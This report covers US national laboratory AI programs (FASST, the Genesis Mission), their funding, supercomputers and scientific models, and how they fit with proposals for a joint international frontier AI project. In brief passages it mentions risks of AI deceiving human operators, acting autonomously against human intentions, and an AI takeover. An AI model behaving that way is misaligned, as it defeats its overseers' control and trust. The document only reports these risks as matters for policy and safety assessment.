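# National laboratory AI for science and a joint international frontier AI project

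## State-run scientific AI and the idea of a joint frontier project

A national laboratory is a research institution that a state owns or mainly funds and to which it gives public missions, such as maintaining nuclear weapons or running particle accelerators. Governments in the United States, China and Europe now build AI for science in and around these laboratories. The American program, the Genesis Mission, aims to use the national laboratories' computers and data for AI. Several authors have proposed that a group of governments build the most capable general-purpose AI in a joint project and allow little or no such work anywhere else. The two ideas are hard to reconcile because a laboratory that owns a very large computer and employs people who can train AI models might be a harmless user of AI or a rival to the joint project.

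### What national laboratories own, and why

The Department of Energy (DOE), which is also responsible for the US nuclear stockpile, owns 17 national laboratories. They date back to the Manhattan Project, the wartime program that built the atomic bomb. DOE's predecessor, the Atomic Energy Commission, then set up the laboratory system to add to what universities and industry could do, according to *The National Laboratory System*, a short history by Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, one of the 17. Some laboratories have a single purpose, such as particle physics at Fermilab, while others, such as Argonne, work across many fields. Contractors manage the laboratories day to day. Each year, DOE's Office of Science grades the contractors at the ten laboratories it oversees, and the grade determines a contractor's fee and its chance of extra years on the contract.

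Few organizations other than governments can afford large scientific machines. PNNL's 2014 brochure *America's National Laboratory System* reports 30 facilities open to outside researchers, including X-ray sources and some of the world's most powerful supercomputers, and nearly 30,000 visiting users a year. The weapons laboratories also need supercomputers because the United States has not carried out an explosive nuclear test since 1992, so they assess ageing warheads largely by simulation.

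National laboratories accumulate data as a by-product of their work. An instrument can produce thirty years of measurements, often in formats that only its own staff understand well, and the weapons laboratories hold the records of more than a thousand nuclear tests. Much of this data exists nowhere else, which makes it attractive to anyone who wants to train a scientific model, but some of it is secret.

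The DOE Office of Science's *Office of Science National Laboratories* lists among the laboratories' tasks the upkeep of capabilities "to which the government requires assured access". A government that sees a capability this way will probably not hand it to a body in which other countries have a vote, at least not without keeping a copy at home.

### Three kinds of AI

Domain-specific AI serves one scientific or technical field. The best-known example is Google DeepMind's AlphaFold, which predicts a protein's folded shape from its amino acid sequence. It is extremely useful to biologists, but nobody could use it to write software or plan a cyberattack.

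A foundation model is a large model trained on broad data and then adapted to many tasks. A scientific foundation model is trained mainly on scientific data. In October 2026 CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, and the French company Mistral signed a statement of intent to build a "Large Physics Model" of this kind. They plan to train it on billions of simulated collisions from CERN's main accelerator and have not disclosed a budget (Constantin, 2026, *CERN and Mistral plan an AI foundation model for particle physics*). Such a model is attractive because research groups can adapt it for their own work instead of each building a separate tool from scratch.

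Frontier models are general-purpose models at or near the highest capability available at a given time, such as OpenAI's newest GPT model. One model can write code, summarise a contract and work through a physics calculation, and its makers did not have to design it separately for any of these tasks.

The boundaries between the three are blurry. A laboratory can turn a general-purpose model into a scientific one by training it further on the laboratory's own papers and measurements, and a frontier model can already do a good deal of science without any adaptation. Anyone drafting a rule that permits scientific AI but forbids frontier AI outside a joint project has to decide how to classify these cases.

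### Training, weights and compute

A current AI model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, and a fixed recipe for combining them with an input to produce an output. Training sets the weights, which start out random. A program feeds in an example, measures how far the output is from the right one, adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error, and repeats this an enormous number of times. Fine-tuning is the same process, but it starts from trained weights and uses a much smaller, more specialised set of examples, so it usually costs a small fraction as much as the original training. Running a model computes outputs without changing the weights.

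A model's weights are a computer file, and anyone with a copy can run the model and modify it, including by fine-tuning away the restraints its makers trained into it. Proposals for a joint project therefore discuss at length who would hold the weights, and they treat theft as seriously as rival research.

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model, and its unit is the FLOP (one floating-point operation, such as a multiplication). For today's language models a standard rule of thumb is

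C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of weights and D the number of tokens, or fragments of text, in the training data. For each token, every weight takes part in about two operations to compute the output and about four more to work out the correction. A model with a trillion weights and 170 trillion tokens of training data would therefore need about 10^27 FLOP.

Forethought, a research organisation that studies how societies might handle very advanced AI, presents a draft treaty in *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026). Member states would need the joint body's approval to train any model above 10^27 FLOP, and the body could change this threshold as techniques improve. A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which an agreement forbids, licenses or monitors a training run.

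A supercomputer that performs 10^18 operations a second, like those national laboratories began to install in 2022, would need 10^9 seconds, or about 32 years, to reach the threshold. AI training can use less precise arithmetic, which such a machine can perform ten times faster, so three years is a fairer estimate. A data centre with 100,000 recent AI chips, each performing about 10^15 operations a second, would need about four months at full use, and perhaps two or three times that in practice. The new AI machines can therefore reach the threshold in a practical amount of time, whoever owns them, while the older scientific machines cannot.

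Compute is appealing as a legal measure in large part because inspectors may be able to estimate it from the number of chips and the electricity they draw. But it doesn't indicate what a model is for, since a physics model and a general-purpose assistant with the same number of weights and amount of data take the same amount of compute to train.

### The case for a single developer

Forethought defines an international project as one that the governments of several countries sponsor and "meaningfully" oversee, with the aim of building artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially all economically useful human tasks more cheaply than people can. Most proposals also require all frontier development to happen inside the project, according to Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026). Forethought would prefer to limit only the most dangerous capabilities,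 above all the ability to automate AI research.

The second element separates a joint project from ordinary scientific cooperation, as a European venture shows. On 2 December 2026 Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland, together with the European Commission, launched the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI). It pools public computing capacity and private investment to create a research laboratory, according to the Élysée's *L'Europe lance EFAI* (2026). Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle* (2026) reports that the private partners have pledged €800 million over five years. Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* puts the initial funding at more than €1 billion, expects work to begin in the second quarter of 2027, and describes the aim as frontier models that would make Europe less reliant on American and Chinese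 suppliers. Several governments are therefore working together at the frontier, but they are doing so to compete with other developers and have no power to stop them.

The main argument for a monopoly is that it would remove the pressure to race. A developer that sees a worrying sign in its model has a reason to stop and investigate, but a rival may overtake it in the meantime. Without rivals, pausing would only delay its work. Forethought thinks that the ability to stop for even a few months could be "hugely valuable" during an intelligence explosion, a period in which AI systems speed up AI research itself. A sole developer could also choose to bring forward helpful uses of AI and hold back some military ones, which is much harder with a competitor close behind.

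The argument depends on how well the project can exclude rivals. Forethought does not expect China to be a founding member of its proposed project. Partly for that reason, it wants the project to do training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than would otherwise happen, to stay well ahead of everyone outside. It accepts that this would bring AGI sooner. At least at first, members would have something closer to a long lead than a true monopoly, and that lead would shrink if outsiders or members' own national programs kept developing AI.

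Advocates also expect a joint project to be more secure, because with one developer there are fewer sets of weights to guard, and governments can impose protective measures that companies might resist. This argument looks strongest when a joint project is compared with private development. A joint project may be less secure than one run by the United States alone, because more participating countries means more people with access and more places to attack, which Forethought lists among the drawbacks.

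Another argument for a joint project is that it would share control. If AI becomes powerful enough to decide the balance between states, people outside the leading country have an obvious interest in not leaving it to one government. So do that country's own citizens, since such a system could help a leader take power permanently. Members of a coalition would each fear domination by the others and would demand checks before joining. But in Forethought's plan, the United States would hold 52% of the votes and could settle most ordinary questions alone, although the most serious decisions would need wider agreement.

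The main worry about a joint project is that its monopoly on frontier AI, which is also its appeal, would remove the competitors who might have restrained it. Forethought's series raises the possibility that, if progress were fast enough, the first project to build AGI could become a de facto world government without anyone having planned it. Forethought sees this as a reason to put several democracies in charge on explicitly temporary terms, though a sceptic could see it as a reason not to create the project at all. A more familiar complaint is bureaucracy. A body that answers to many governments may decide slowly and lose its lead, or may be bad at a difficult technical job, and Forethought counts an AI takeover among the possible results of such incompetence.

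Forethought concludes that an international project is probably the best feasible option, but says it is not confident, largely for the reasons above. Nobody has run such a project, so the evidence on both sides consists of reasoning and analogy.

### Where international efforts stand

No joint frontier project exists as of December 2026, and that autumn's diplomacy was about common rules rather than joint development. In September, leaders from 20 countries and the European Commission asked UN members to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI crosses certain capability thresholds (President of the Republic of Finland, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*, 2026). It would oversee AI developers, not build AI itself. On 9 November, nine heads of state or government and nine companies, including OpenAI and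 Anthropic, signed the Paris Call, which provides for a shared framework for evaluating frontier models, clearer accountability and faster warnings about incidents (Government of the Netherlands, *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security*, 2026). Neither the United States nor China signed, and the French safety group CeSIA criticised the text as too weak (Stanciuc, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth*, 2026). Two weeks later, at a summit in Barbados, UN Secretary-General António Guterres urged states to agree within a year on a framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight. The host, Prime Minister Mia Mottley, said every country should be able to build, test and use AI on its own terms (Xinhua, *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide*, 2026).

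### Two questions

Mottley's wish is compatible with a frontier monopoly only if "AI" means something different in each. That may be possible, since states might give up frontier development but keep their models of proteins, plasmas and weather. The first question is whether they would insist on keeping those models. The answer depends on what they now treat as national, down to particular machines and data sets, and on what they have held back when sharing other powerful technologies.

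Those surviving programs might help a joint project, since a government is more likely to sign an agreement that leaves its laboratories alone. But they would also leave every member with large computers and a trained staff at home. A state that regretted signing could turn both back to frontier work, perhaps within months. Writers on arms control use the term "breakout" for quickly resuming forbidden work with permitted facilities and people.

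## From FASST to the Genesis Mission: law, money and organisation in the United States

The United States has tried twice to build a government AI program around its national laboratories. In 2024 the Biden administration proposed FASST (Frontiers in Artificial Intelligence for Science, Security and Technology), but Congress never passed the bill that would have created it. In November 2025 President Trump launched the Genesis Mission by executive order, and his officials have been seeking funding for it since.

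### FASST

DOE announced FASST in May 2024 and published a roadmap in July. *DOE Announces Roadmap for New Initiative for Artificial Intelligence in Science* (2024) gives the aim as building "the world's most powerful integrated scientific AI systems" with the 17 laboratories, universities and companies. The argument for it was that government had fallen behind industry. Companies were training the most capable models and had little commercial reason to apply them to warheads or fusion plasmas. A government that wanted to use AI for such purposes, and to understand the technology well enough to judge its risks, would need its own computers and staff.

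The U.S. Senate's *Department of Energy AI Act* (2024), which Senators Joe Manchin and Lisa Murkowski introduced to set up FASST, described DOE's open and classified datasets as "a unique asset to rapidly develop frontier AI models". That was probably optimistic, since general-purpose models learn mostly from text and code, but the data would help a scientific model. According to Utility Dive, Manchin also argued that using the existing laboratories would be cheaper and faster than starting from scratch.

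The program had four pillars, each of which depended on the ones before it:

1. Data: DOE would collect its scientific data and put it into a form suitable for training.
2. Computing: it would develop and buy the machines to train on.
3. Models: it would build foundation models, some for open science and some for national security.
4. Applications: the laboratories would adapt those models to particular problems in science, energy and defence.

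The bill also provided for at least eight AI research centres at national laboratories, at least 500 new researchers, and a program to assess the risks of AI systems. The listed risks included helping someone design a nuclear weapon, deceiving a human operator and acting autonomously against human intentions.

If Congress had passed this bill, frontier AI would have become part of DOE's job. The sponsors defined frontier AI to include models more capable than the most advanced existing ones, and any model with more than a trillion parameters. With enough training data, a model of that size would cross the compute threshold in Forethought's draft treaty. DOE would therefore have had a legal duty to pursue the kind of work that a joint project would reserve for itself. The sponsors also wanted DOE to form partnerships on frontier systems with international organisations "aligned with the interests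 of the United States".

Congress normally funds a program in two steps. It first authorises the program, often with a maximum sum, and then appropriates money in a separate law, usually every year. The FASST bill as introduced authorised $2.4 billion a year for five years, or $12 billion in total. Even if it had passed, DOE would still have needed Congress to appropriate the money each year. *DOE proposes AI to accelerate energy research* (Dabbs, 2024) noted at the time that the plan depended on Congress for funding.

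The Senate's energy committee reported the bill in November 2024. The committee kept the program but dropped the $2.4 billion and the guaranteed minimum of $30 million a year for each research centre. Congress did not act on the bill before its term ended in January 2025, so it lapsed. AGORA, a database of AI legislation, now lists it as defunct (*Department of Energy AI Act*, 2024). A smaller DOE bill, described in AGORA's *Department of Energy Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (2024), would have provided $300 million a year from 2025 to 2030 but also failed.

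### Executive Order 14363

In an executive order, a president can tell federal agencies how to use the powers and funds they already have, but only Congress can appropriate money or grant new legal authority. *Launching the Genesis Mission* (White House, 2025), the order of 24 November 2025, therefore repeatedly includes the phrase "subject to available appropriations". A later president could revoke the order without Congress.

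The president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, provides general leadership and coordinates the agencies. The Secretary of Energy, Chris Wright, carries out the mission within DOE and may name a senior political appointee to run it day to day. That appointee is Darío Gil, DOE's Under Secretary for Science. McKenzie (2025), in *FYI science policy briefs*, reported that a reorganisation in the same month also put Gil in charge of five offices, including the existing Office of Science and a new office for AI and quantum technology. The Office of Science funds much of American physics.

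Wright's main task under the order is to build the American Science and Security Platform, a single system that will join the laboratories' computers, data, models and experimental equipment. Agencies are to use it on a list of national challenges in six priority domains: advanced manufacturing, biotechnology, critical materials, nuclear fission and fusion, quantum information science, and semiconductors.

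The mission's best-known goal is to "double the productivity and impact of American research and innovation within a decade", wording that DOE was using by February 2026, as quoted in Nuclear News' *DOE publishes 26 Genesis Mission AI challenges for energy and national security* (2026). DOE adopted the goal separately, and it does not appear in the order. Doubling in ten years requires growth of about 7% a year. Progress will be hard to judge because officials have not kept to one measure. The White House has also spoken of doubling "R&D output", which the country could in principle achieve by spending twice as much, with no gain in productivity.

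The order set five deadlines within its first 270 days.

| Deadline | Task | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 60 days (23 January 2026) | Send the White House at least 20 challenges | Probably met: DOE published 26 in February |
| 90 days (22 February) | Identify available federal computing, storage and networks | Internal task, hard to check |
| 120 days (24 March) | Choose the first data and models, and plan how to add more data securely | In doubt: related security work was unfinished on 27 March |
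| 240 days (22 July) | Review the laboratories' capacity for robotic, AI-directed experiments | Internal task, hard to check |
| 270 days (21 August) | Seek to demonstrate the Platform on at least one challenge | Met, on a lenient reading |

The order does not require DOE to publish the results of these tasks, so outsiders can check only the deadlines for work that had a public result. Wright had 60 days to list the challenges, and the White House had another 30 to review the list. The list was published in mid-February, within the combined 90 days, but this doesn't prove that Wright met his 60-day deadline.

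The evidence is less favourable on the 120-day deadline of 24 March, by which the order required a plan for adding datasets securely. In a presentation dated 27 March, the Department of Energy (2026) said a group of experts was still "devising" a plan for cybersecurity and user vetting. The two plans are not quite the same, but it would be odd to finish one without the other.

According to FedScoop, laboratory staff demonstrated a working single sign-on for the Platform in July that lets people at partner institutions log in through their own institution. In June the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of DOE responsible for nuclear weapons, had unveiled Aires Tide, an experimental flight vehicle that engineers designed with AI and built partly by 3D printing. NNSA (2026) called it the "first tangible demonstration of the platform". Both came before 21 August, and the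 order only asked DOE to "seek to demonstrate" an initial capability, but they are a modest start compared with the integrated system that the order describes.

### Challenges, awards and the consortium

DOE began awarding money before it published the challenges. In December 2025 it announced $320 million for AI projects, largely at national laboratories, including $30 million for Argonne (Zhang 2025, *Genesis Mission Starting to Take Shape*). In the spring it invited teams to apply for another $293 million to work on the 26 challenges.

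The Department of Energy (DOE) announced the results on 22 July 2026 at a summit in Washington. *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects Selected* (2026) lists 278 projects with 342 participating institutions. Universities lead 168 of the projects, national laboratories 87, companies 19 and nonprofit organisations four. The largest, worth $60 million over three years, applies AI to the construction and operation of nuclear facilities. It accounts for about a fifth of the money, according to the American Institute of Physics newsletter *The Week of July 27, 2026* (2026). The other 277 projects therefore average less than $1 million each, which might pay for a small team but not for training a large general-purpose model. DOE also warned that selection did not yet commit it to pay, since it still had to negotiate the terms of each award.

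Laboratories lead fewer than a third of the July projects. If a ban on AI development exempted "national laboratories" as institutions, it would still apply to most of the program's own teams, unless the exemption also covered outside researchers who use the laboratories' machines.

On 8 October DOE added 12 larger "Phase II" awards worth $159 million, about $13 million each, and six smaller ones. DOE's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026) puts the first-year total at 297 projects, one more than the sum of the July and October figures. The company Commonwealth Fusion Systems will build a detailed simulation, or digital twin, of its fusion demonstration device for operators to use in planning and tuning the device's operation. The University of California San Diego will enlarge a database of RNA structures fivefold so that models can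 learn from it. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory leads work on software that designs and runs particle accelerators. Most of this is domain-specific AI, and it is hard to imagine another government objecting to it on safety grounds.

Companies, laboratories and universities also cooperate through the Genesis Mission Consortium. It grew from about 40 organisations in July to about 70 by late November, according to *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding* (Wilkinson, 2026). By then industry had committed $2.5 billion to the mission, much of it as computing time and access to models.

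### What "Super Intelligence" means in federal documents

DOE's October announcement describes the projects as work in "Super Intelligence (SI)", though in July the department called the same kind of work AI. The term changed because President Trump signed an executive order on 29 September that told federal agencies to say "Super Intelligence" when they mean AI. The order left the legal definition of AI unchanged, as the law firm Arnold & Porter explained in *What's In A Name?* (2026).

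The switch is visible within the October document. One project is titled "Multi-agent AI Expert for Subsurface Reasoning and Optimization", which its team presumably chose before the order, but DOE's summary describes an "SI platform" for managing geothermal reservoirs.

In most writing on AI risk, superintelligence means a system far more capable than any human at nearly everything, and some proposed agreements would ban or delay it. A federal document that mentions "Super Intelligence" does not claim that level of capability. A negotiator who assumed it did could mistake a program for mapping hot rock for a dangerous attempt to build such a system.

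### What the $5 billion counts

At the July summit Kratsios announced that Genesis had grown from a DOE program into a government-wide one, backed by more than $5 billion. The White House put the number of participating agencies at more than 15, while FedScoop's *NASA, DOD and others join Energy Department-led Genesis Mission* (2026) puts it at 20. The agencies include the Defense Department (which the administration calls the Department of War), the Department of Health and Human Services, NASA and the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of American university research.

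They brought the number of challenges from 26 to 33. Researchers are to train models on veterans' health records and genomes, search more than 150 petabytes of NASA data for discoveries, and build laboratories where robots carry out experiments. Other challenges directly serve the nuclear arsenal. In one, the Defense Department and NNSA will use AI agents to reduce the time needed to design, test and certify conventional and nuclear weapon components.

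The money is not a new fund. According to the White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026), the figure refers to "Federal commitments", and the agencies' contributions consist of research awards, funding opportunities, specialised datasets and research facilities. The announcement has no breakdown, but several agencies named sums of their own:

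- The Defense Department expected to commit over $200 million in fiscal year 2026 and over $1.3 billion in 2027.
- NSF announced $400 million for a network of 20 automated laboratories, $83 million for data infrastructure and up to $100 million for datasets, according to UIDP, an association for research partnerships between universities and companies.
- DOE provided over $250 million for the July awards.
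- NASA's administrator estimated over $100 million in the next few years.

Together these come to about $2.4 billion, a little under half of the total. More than half of that sum is Defense Department money for a fiscal year whose budget Congress had not yet passed. Kovac (2026) reported in *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research* that the money would come from NSF, NASA and other agencies, and that Kratsios told a House committee the same day that total federal research funding would fall in 2027. The $5 billion is best understood as an estimate of the existing and planned spending that agencies have now placed under the Genesis name.

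### The dispute over research funds

DOE's own share has a similar origin. Most of it comes from the department's regular appropriations, according to *Picking the Right Challenges for Genesis Mission*, an analysis by the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank. Some of that money went to projects the Office of Science was already funding. Some came from the discretionary funds that laboratories spend on research of their own choosing, and some from the large 2025 budget law.

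Critics therefore accuse DOE of funding Genesis at the expense of other science. At the launch, Cho reported fears that the Office of Science, with a budget of about $8 billion, could be reduced to whatever work didn't fit the new priorities. "We can't abandon the rest of science," one longtime observer of the department said. In April, *Trump's $293 Million Bet to Supercharge Science Faces Spending Headwinds* (Liu, 2026) noted that agencies leading the AI work faced significant budget cuts themselves.

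In an interview with Zhang (2026) on the mission's first anniversary, published as *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*, Gil disputed reports that his office was diverting research funds. The disagreement is partly about what counts as diversion. Other scientists lose nothing if DOE puts the Genesis label on a machine-learning project it was going to fund anyway, but some lose funding if it hires a new Genesis team out of a fixed budget. The award totals do not separate these cases, so they do not show how much money has moved.

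New money would ease the conflict, and Gil has spent much of 2026 asking for it. "We are limited by funding," he told Wilkinson in November. The White House requested $1.2 billion for DOE's AI and quantum office in fiscal year 2027, but both chambers of Congress rejected that plan. A Senate draft from November would allow up to about $467.8 million for Genesis work across three DOE offices. In early December DOE was still running on a stopgap law that holds spending at 2026 levels until 11 December. If Congress approves roughly the Senate figure, Genesis will either stay much smaller than its director wants or draw more heavily on the rest of DOE's research budget.

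### How the two programs differ

FASST and Genesis share a basic design, in which DOE prepares its data, buys AI computers, trains scientific models and applies them to problems of national importance. Their stated purposes also overlap, despite the change of president. DOE presented FASST as AI "for the public good", with clean energy among the main benefits, but it also promised to "solidify domestic leadership", and Manchin wanted the country to act "before our adversaries do". Trump's order puts international competition first, opening with a "race for global technology dominance" and comparing the effort to the Manhattan Project.

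The larger difference in purpose is that the FASST bill would have made DOE both a developer of frontier models and an assessor of their dangers, while the Genesis order assigns it neither role. The order calls for scientific, domain-specific models. It has a good deal on cybersecurity but no program to test whether AI systems deceive their operators or help people build weapons. On paper, then, Genesis is easier to reconcile with a joint frontier project than FASST would have been. However, the order also calls for computers capable of "large-scale model training", and these could train a general-purpose model as well as a scientific one.

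FASST was a much larger plan than Genesis financially, but it never received the sum its sponsors proposed. The awards DOE announced in the first year of Genesis total at most about $780 million, some of it spread over several years. That is around a third of what the FASST bill would have authorised for a single year. The Senate's draft figure for 2027 is about a fifth of the bill's annual amount.

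Genesis also has a weaker legal basis than FASST would have had. A law creating FASST would have bound later presidents until Congress repealed it, but a president can narrow or end Genesis with another executive order. A president who joined an international project could easily offer this as a concession, and the next president could just as easily restore Genesis. Other governments would therefore have reason to ask for something harder to reverse, such as limits on the computers.

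The FASST bill provided for DOE to distribute datasets where appropriate and to build models for open science alongside classified ones. The Genesis order leans towards controlled access, with vetted users and protection for trade secrets. DOE's practice has since become somewhat more open. In August 2026 the Department of Energy (2026) launched the Genesis Open Models Initiative, which is to produce open-weight scientific foundation models that anyone can download. Researchers abroad would benefit from these models without a treaty, but DOE could not recall the copies if a later agreement restricted such models.

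## How the Genesis platform works and what it takes from private AI companies

The open models are a small product of a much larger project to build the American Science and Security Platform (the Platform). Private companies supply much of the Platform, including the chips and most of the general-purpose AI that laboratory staff use.

### How the parts fit together

Power Magazine lists five kinds of component the order requires: computers, AI tools (including agents), domain-specific foundation models, secure access to federal datasets, and equipment for AI-assisted experiments and manufacturing. An agent is an AI model that takes actions by itself, such as running a simulation, reading the output and choosing the next one to run. The laboratories already had some of each component but no easy way to use them together. The Department of Energy's *The Genesis Mission Platform* describes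 the goal as a "single, coordinated SI-driven discovery system", where SI is the new federal term for AI.

Suppose a physicist wants to train a model on X-ray measurements from one laboratory, using a computer at another. Until now this has usually meant getting an account and a security approval at each, and finding some way to move a very large file between them. DOE wants the American Science Cloud to take over this work. Despite its name, the cloud is mostly software that runs on the laboratories' own computers, with some commercial capacity added. The Department of Energy's March presentation shows four main groups of services:

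- Data services catalogue datasets, clean them and move them to where a user needs them.
- Model services hold a catalogue of trained models and let users fine-tune them.
- At-scale services train and run large models and carry out simulations.
- An agentic framework uses reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, to plan a task and coordinate the other services.

The cloud started with 17 infrastructure partners, including the computing centres at Oak Ridge, Argonne and Berkeley, the high-speed network that links the laboratories, and a digital twin of DIII-D, a fusion device in San Diego. The data, model and at-scale services could work without commercial frontier AI. The agentic framework, however, is only as good as the reasoning model inside it, and frontier developers compete to make their models better at planning and using tools.

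A second group, the Transformational AI Models Consortium, writes software that the project teams can reuse. Some of its staff work as "data detectives", finding out which laboratory has which data. Others work on evaluation, agents, safety and security, and "AI self improvement". DOE's overview doesn't define that last term, so an inspector would have to ask what it covers. It could mean something as modest as a fusion model that retrains itself on new measurements, or it could mean AI that improves AI, which is the ability Forethought most wants to restrict.

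### The supercomputers

Lux, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, is the first Genesis supercomputer in operation. Amir (2026) reported its opening on 20 November in *AMD opens up its new Lux supercomputer*. StorageReview's *AMD's Lux becomes the first Genesis Mission supercomputer* had reported that funded projects were expected to start in October. AMD's original target was early 2026. Most of the other machines are still at the planning stage.

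| Machine | Laboratory | Main chips | Companies | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lux | Oak Ridge | AMD MI355X | AMD, HPE, Oracle | Open since November 2026 |
| Equinox | Argonne | 10,000 Nvidia Blackwell | Nvidia, Oracle | Due in 2026, but still in planning in mid-2026 |
| Solstice | Argonne | 100,000 Nvidia Blackwell | Nvidia, Oracle | In planning in mid-2026, no firm date |
| Discovery | Oak Ridge | AMD | AMD, HPE | Due in 2028 |
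| Doudna | Berkeley | Nvidia Vera Rubin | Nvidia, Dell | Planned |
| Mission and Vision | Los Alamos | Nvidia Vera Rubin | Nvidia, HPE | Planned |

Solstice would be by far the largest AI machine in DOE's laboratories. Argonne National Laboratory announced it with 100,000 Blackwell chips, and Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and partners to build seven AI supercomputers for the U.S. gov't* describes it as a 200-megawatt project. It has no firm public delivery date, and as of mid-2026 Argonne still described both Solstice and the smaller Equinox as "in the planning stages".

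Tom's Hardware gives Solstice and Equinox a combined speed of 2,200 exaflops (an exaflop here is 10^18 operations a second). This isn't directly comparable with the one exaflop that Oak Ridge's Frontier was the first machine to reach, in 2022, because Frontier's figure is for 64-bit arithmetic, which physics simulations often need. Dividing 2,200 exaflops among 110,000 chips gives 20 petaflops each, a speed that a Blackwell chip reaches only with 4-bit numbers and under favourable conditions. With the 16-bit numbers common in AI training, the chip runs at about an eighth of that speed. Solstice would still be far ahead of anything DOE now has for AI, though by less than the advertised figure implies.

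DOE's overall total has a similar problem. Idaho National Laboratory says the department's supercomputers provide more than 4,000 exaflops at low precision and use about 230 megawatts. The exaflops figure almost certainly includes unbuilt machines, since Solstice and Equinox would account for more than half of it. If so, the power figure seems too low, because Solstice alone would use most of those 230 megawatts.

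The ownership of DOE's supercomputers has changed along with their size. DOE has traditionally bought or leased its supercomputers and let scientists apply for time on them. Oak Ridge National Laboratory says AMD is "co-investing with DOE" in Lux. A DOE official told Reuters in October 2025 that under the AMD partnership, the department would host the computers, the companies would provide the machines and capital, and both sides would share the computing power. DOE lists Equinox and Solstice as partnerships with Oracle and Nvidia. A company may therefore have a right to use part of a machine at a national laboratory, and a treaty that exempted "national laboratory computers" would have to specify whether the exemption covers that part.

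The hardware doesn't limit such a company to science. Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *ORNL, AMD and HPE to deliver DOE's newest AI supercomputers* (2025) describes Lux as a system for "large-scale AI training and distributed inference" (inference means running trained models), which would describe a commercial data centre equally well.

### Data and the laboratories' own models

Scientific datasets are rarely ready for training. A column of temperatures is useless to a model unless someone has recorded the units, the instrument and its calibration. If those details are missing, the only person who knows them may have retired. One Genesis challenge is to digitise eight decades of American nuclear research and make it searchable. Before a model can learn from some of those records, staff must also decide who may see them.

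Several teams are already building domain models on such data. Fusion-FM is intended to be a foundation model for plasmas held in place by magnets, and SYNAPS-I is one for images from X-ray and neutron sources. The Prometheus project works on the autonomous design of nuclear power plants. The laboratories are well suited to this work because they have the data and few companies have a reason to do it.

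The laboratories have had more trouble with large language models. Argonne's AuroraGPT project set out to train such models for science on the laboratory's Aurora supercomputer, and started with a 7-billion-parameter model. This gave the laboratory useful practice in training models, but commercial models were already far larger.

The company Arcee AI leads development of DOE's newer effort, Genesis-Science-1, while laboratory scientists supply reviewed material, according to *Announcing Genesis-Science-1, an Open-Weight Model for Scientific Research* (2026). Contributors can offer text, code and documentation for the early stages of training. For the later stages, DOE wants worked examples and automatically checked tasks that the model can practise by trial and error. Each offer must pass five reviews, including one on rights and handling. The first contributors had two weeks between the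 application deadline and delivery, so they probably sent material that was already in good order.

Arcee's largest earlier model has 400 billion weights and uses only a fraction of them for each token. Genesis-Science-1 won't end DOE's dependence on private companies, but the laboratories could keep running and modifying an open-weight model if Arcee went bankrupt or fell out with DOE.

### One project through the loop

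The Platform's purpose is to close a loop in which data trains a model, the model suggests an experiment, and the result improves the model. The fusion project led by the company Commonwealth Fusion Systems is a good example. The company is building SPARC, a tokamak, which is a ring-shaped chamber where magnets hold a plasma hot enough for atomic nuclei to fuse. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards* (2026) gives the aim of its digital twin but no results. A twin of a tokamak usually works roughly like this:

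1. Engineers collect measurements from earlier tokamaks, such as DIII-D, and add the results of physics simulations.
2. They train a surrogate model, a fast approximation of the slow simulation, to predict how the plasma will respond to a given set of magnet currents and heating.
3. A search program, or an agent, tries thousands of settings on the surrogate and proposes the most promising ones for the next pulse.
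4. Physicists and operators check the proposal against the machine's limits and their own judgement, then accept, change or reject it.
5. The tokamak runs a pulse, which in SPARC should last about ten seconds, and the instruments record it.
6. Engineers compare the measurements with the prediction and retrain the model where it was wrong.

People make the important decision in the fourth step, but automatic controls and protective systems take over during the pulse because nobody can react fast enough. The Department of Energy's general policy also leans toward human judgment. On its *Genesis Mission* site, the department describes the program as "AI for discovery, not automation" and, for quantum algorithms, makes scientists responsible for validating what AI proposes.

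The loop can fail in several places. The most obvious danger for SPARC is that the twin will have to extrapolate beyond its training data. The company designed SPARC to produce more energy from fusion than goes into heating the plasma, which no tokamak has yet done. The search in the third step makes this worse. A program that looks for the best predicted outcome will tend to find settings where the model overestimates the result, just as the winner of an auction tends to be whoever overestimated the value most. A slower problem arises if operators accept only proposals near what they already know. The new data will then cover little of the rest of the range, and the model will look more accurate than it is.

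### What has been measured

The best-documented results from this kind of loop predate Genesis. In *Avoiding fusion plasma tearing instability with deep reinforcement learning*, Seo and colleagues (2024) trained a controller on past DIII-D data. One network estimated the risk of tearing, an instability that can end a pulse abruptly. The controller learned to adjust the heating and the plasma's shape to keep pressure high and the estimated risk below a set limit. It did this on DIII-D itself under conditions that favour tearing. This is good evidence that a small specialised model can control a plasma in real time, although the tests covered few pulses on a single machine.

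An autonomous laboratory needs less human help because AI uses earlier results to choose experiments and robots carry them out. *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* (Szymanski et al., 2023) describes one at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory. Models trained on published papers suggested recipes for inorganic powders, robots mixed and heated them, and another model identified the products from X-ray patterns. When a recipe failed, the system chose a new one. The team reported that the laboratory made 41 of 58 target compounds in 17 days.

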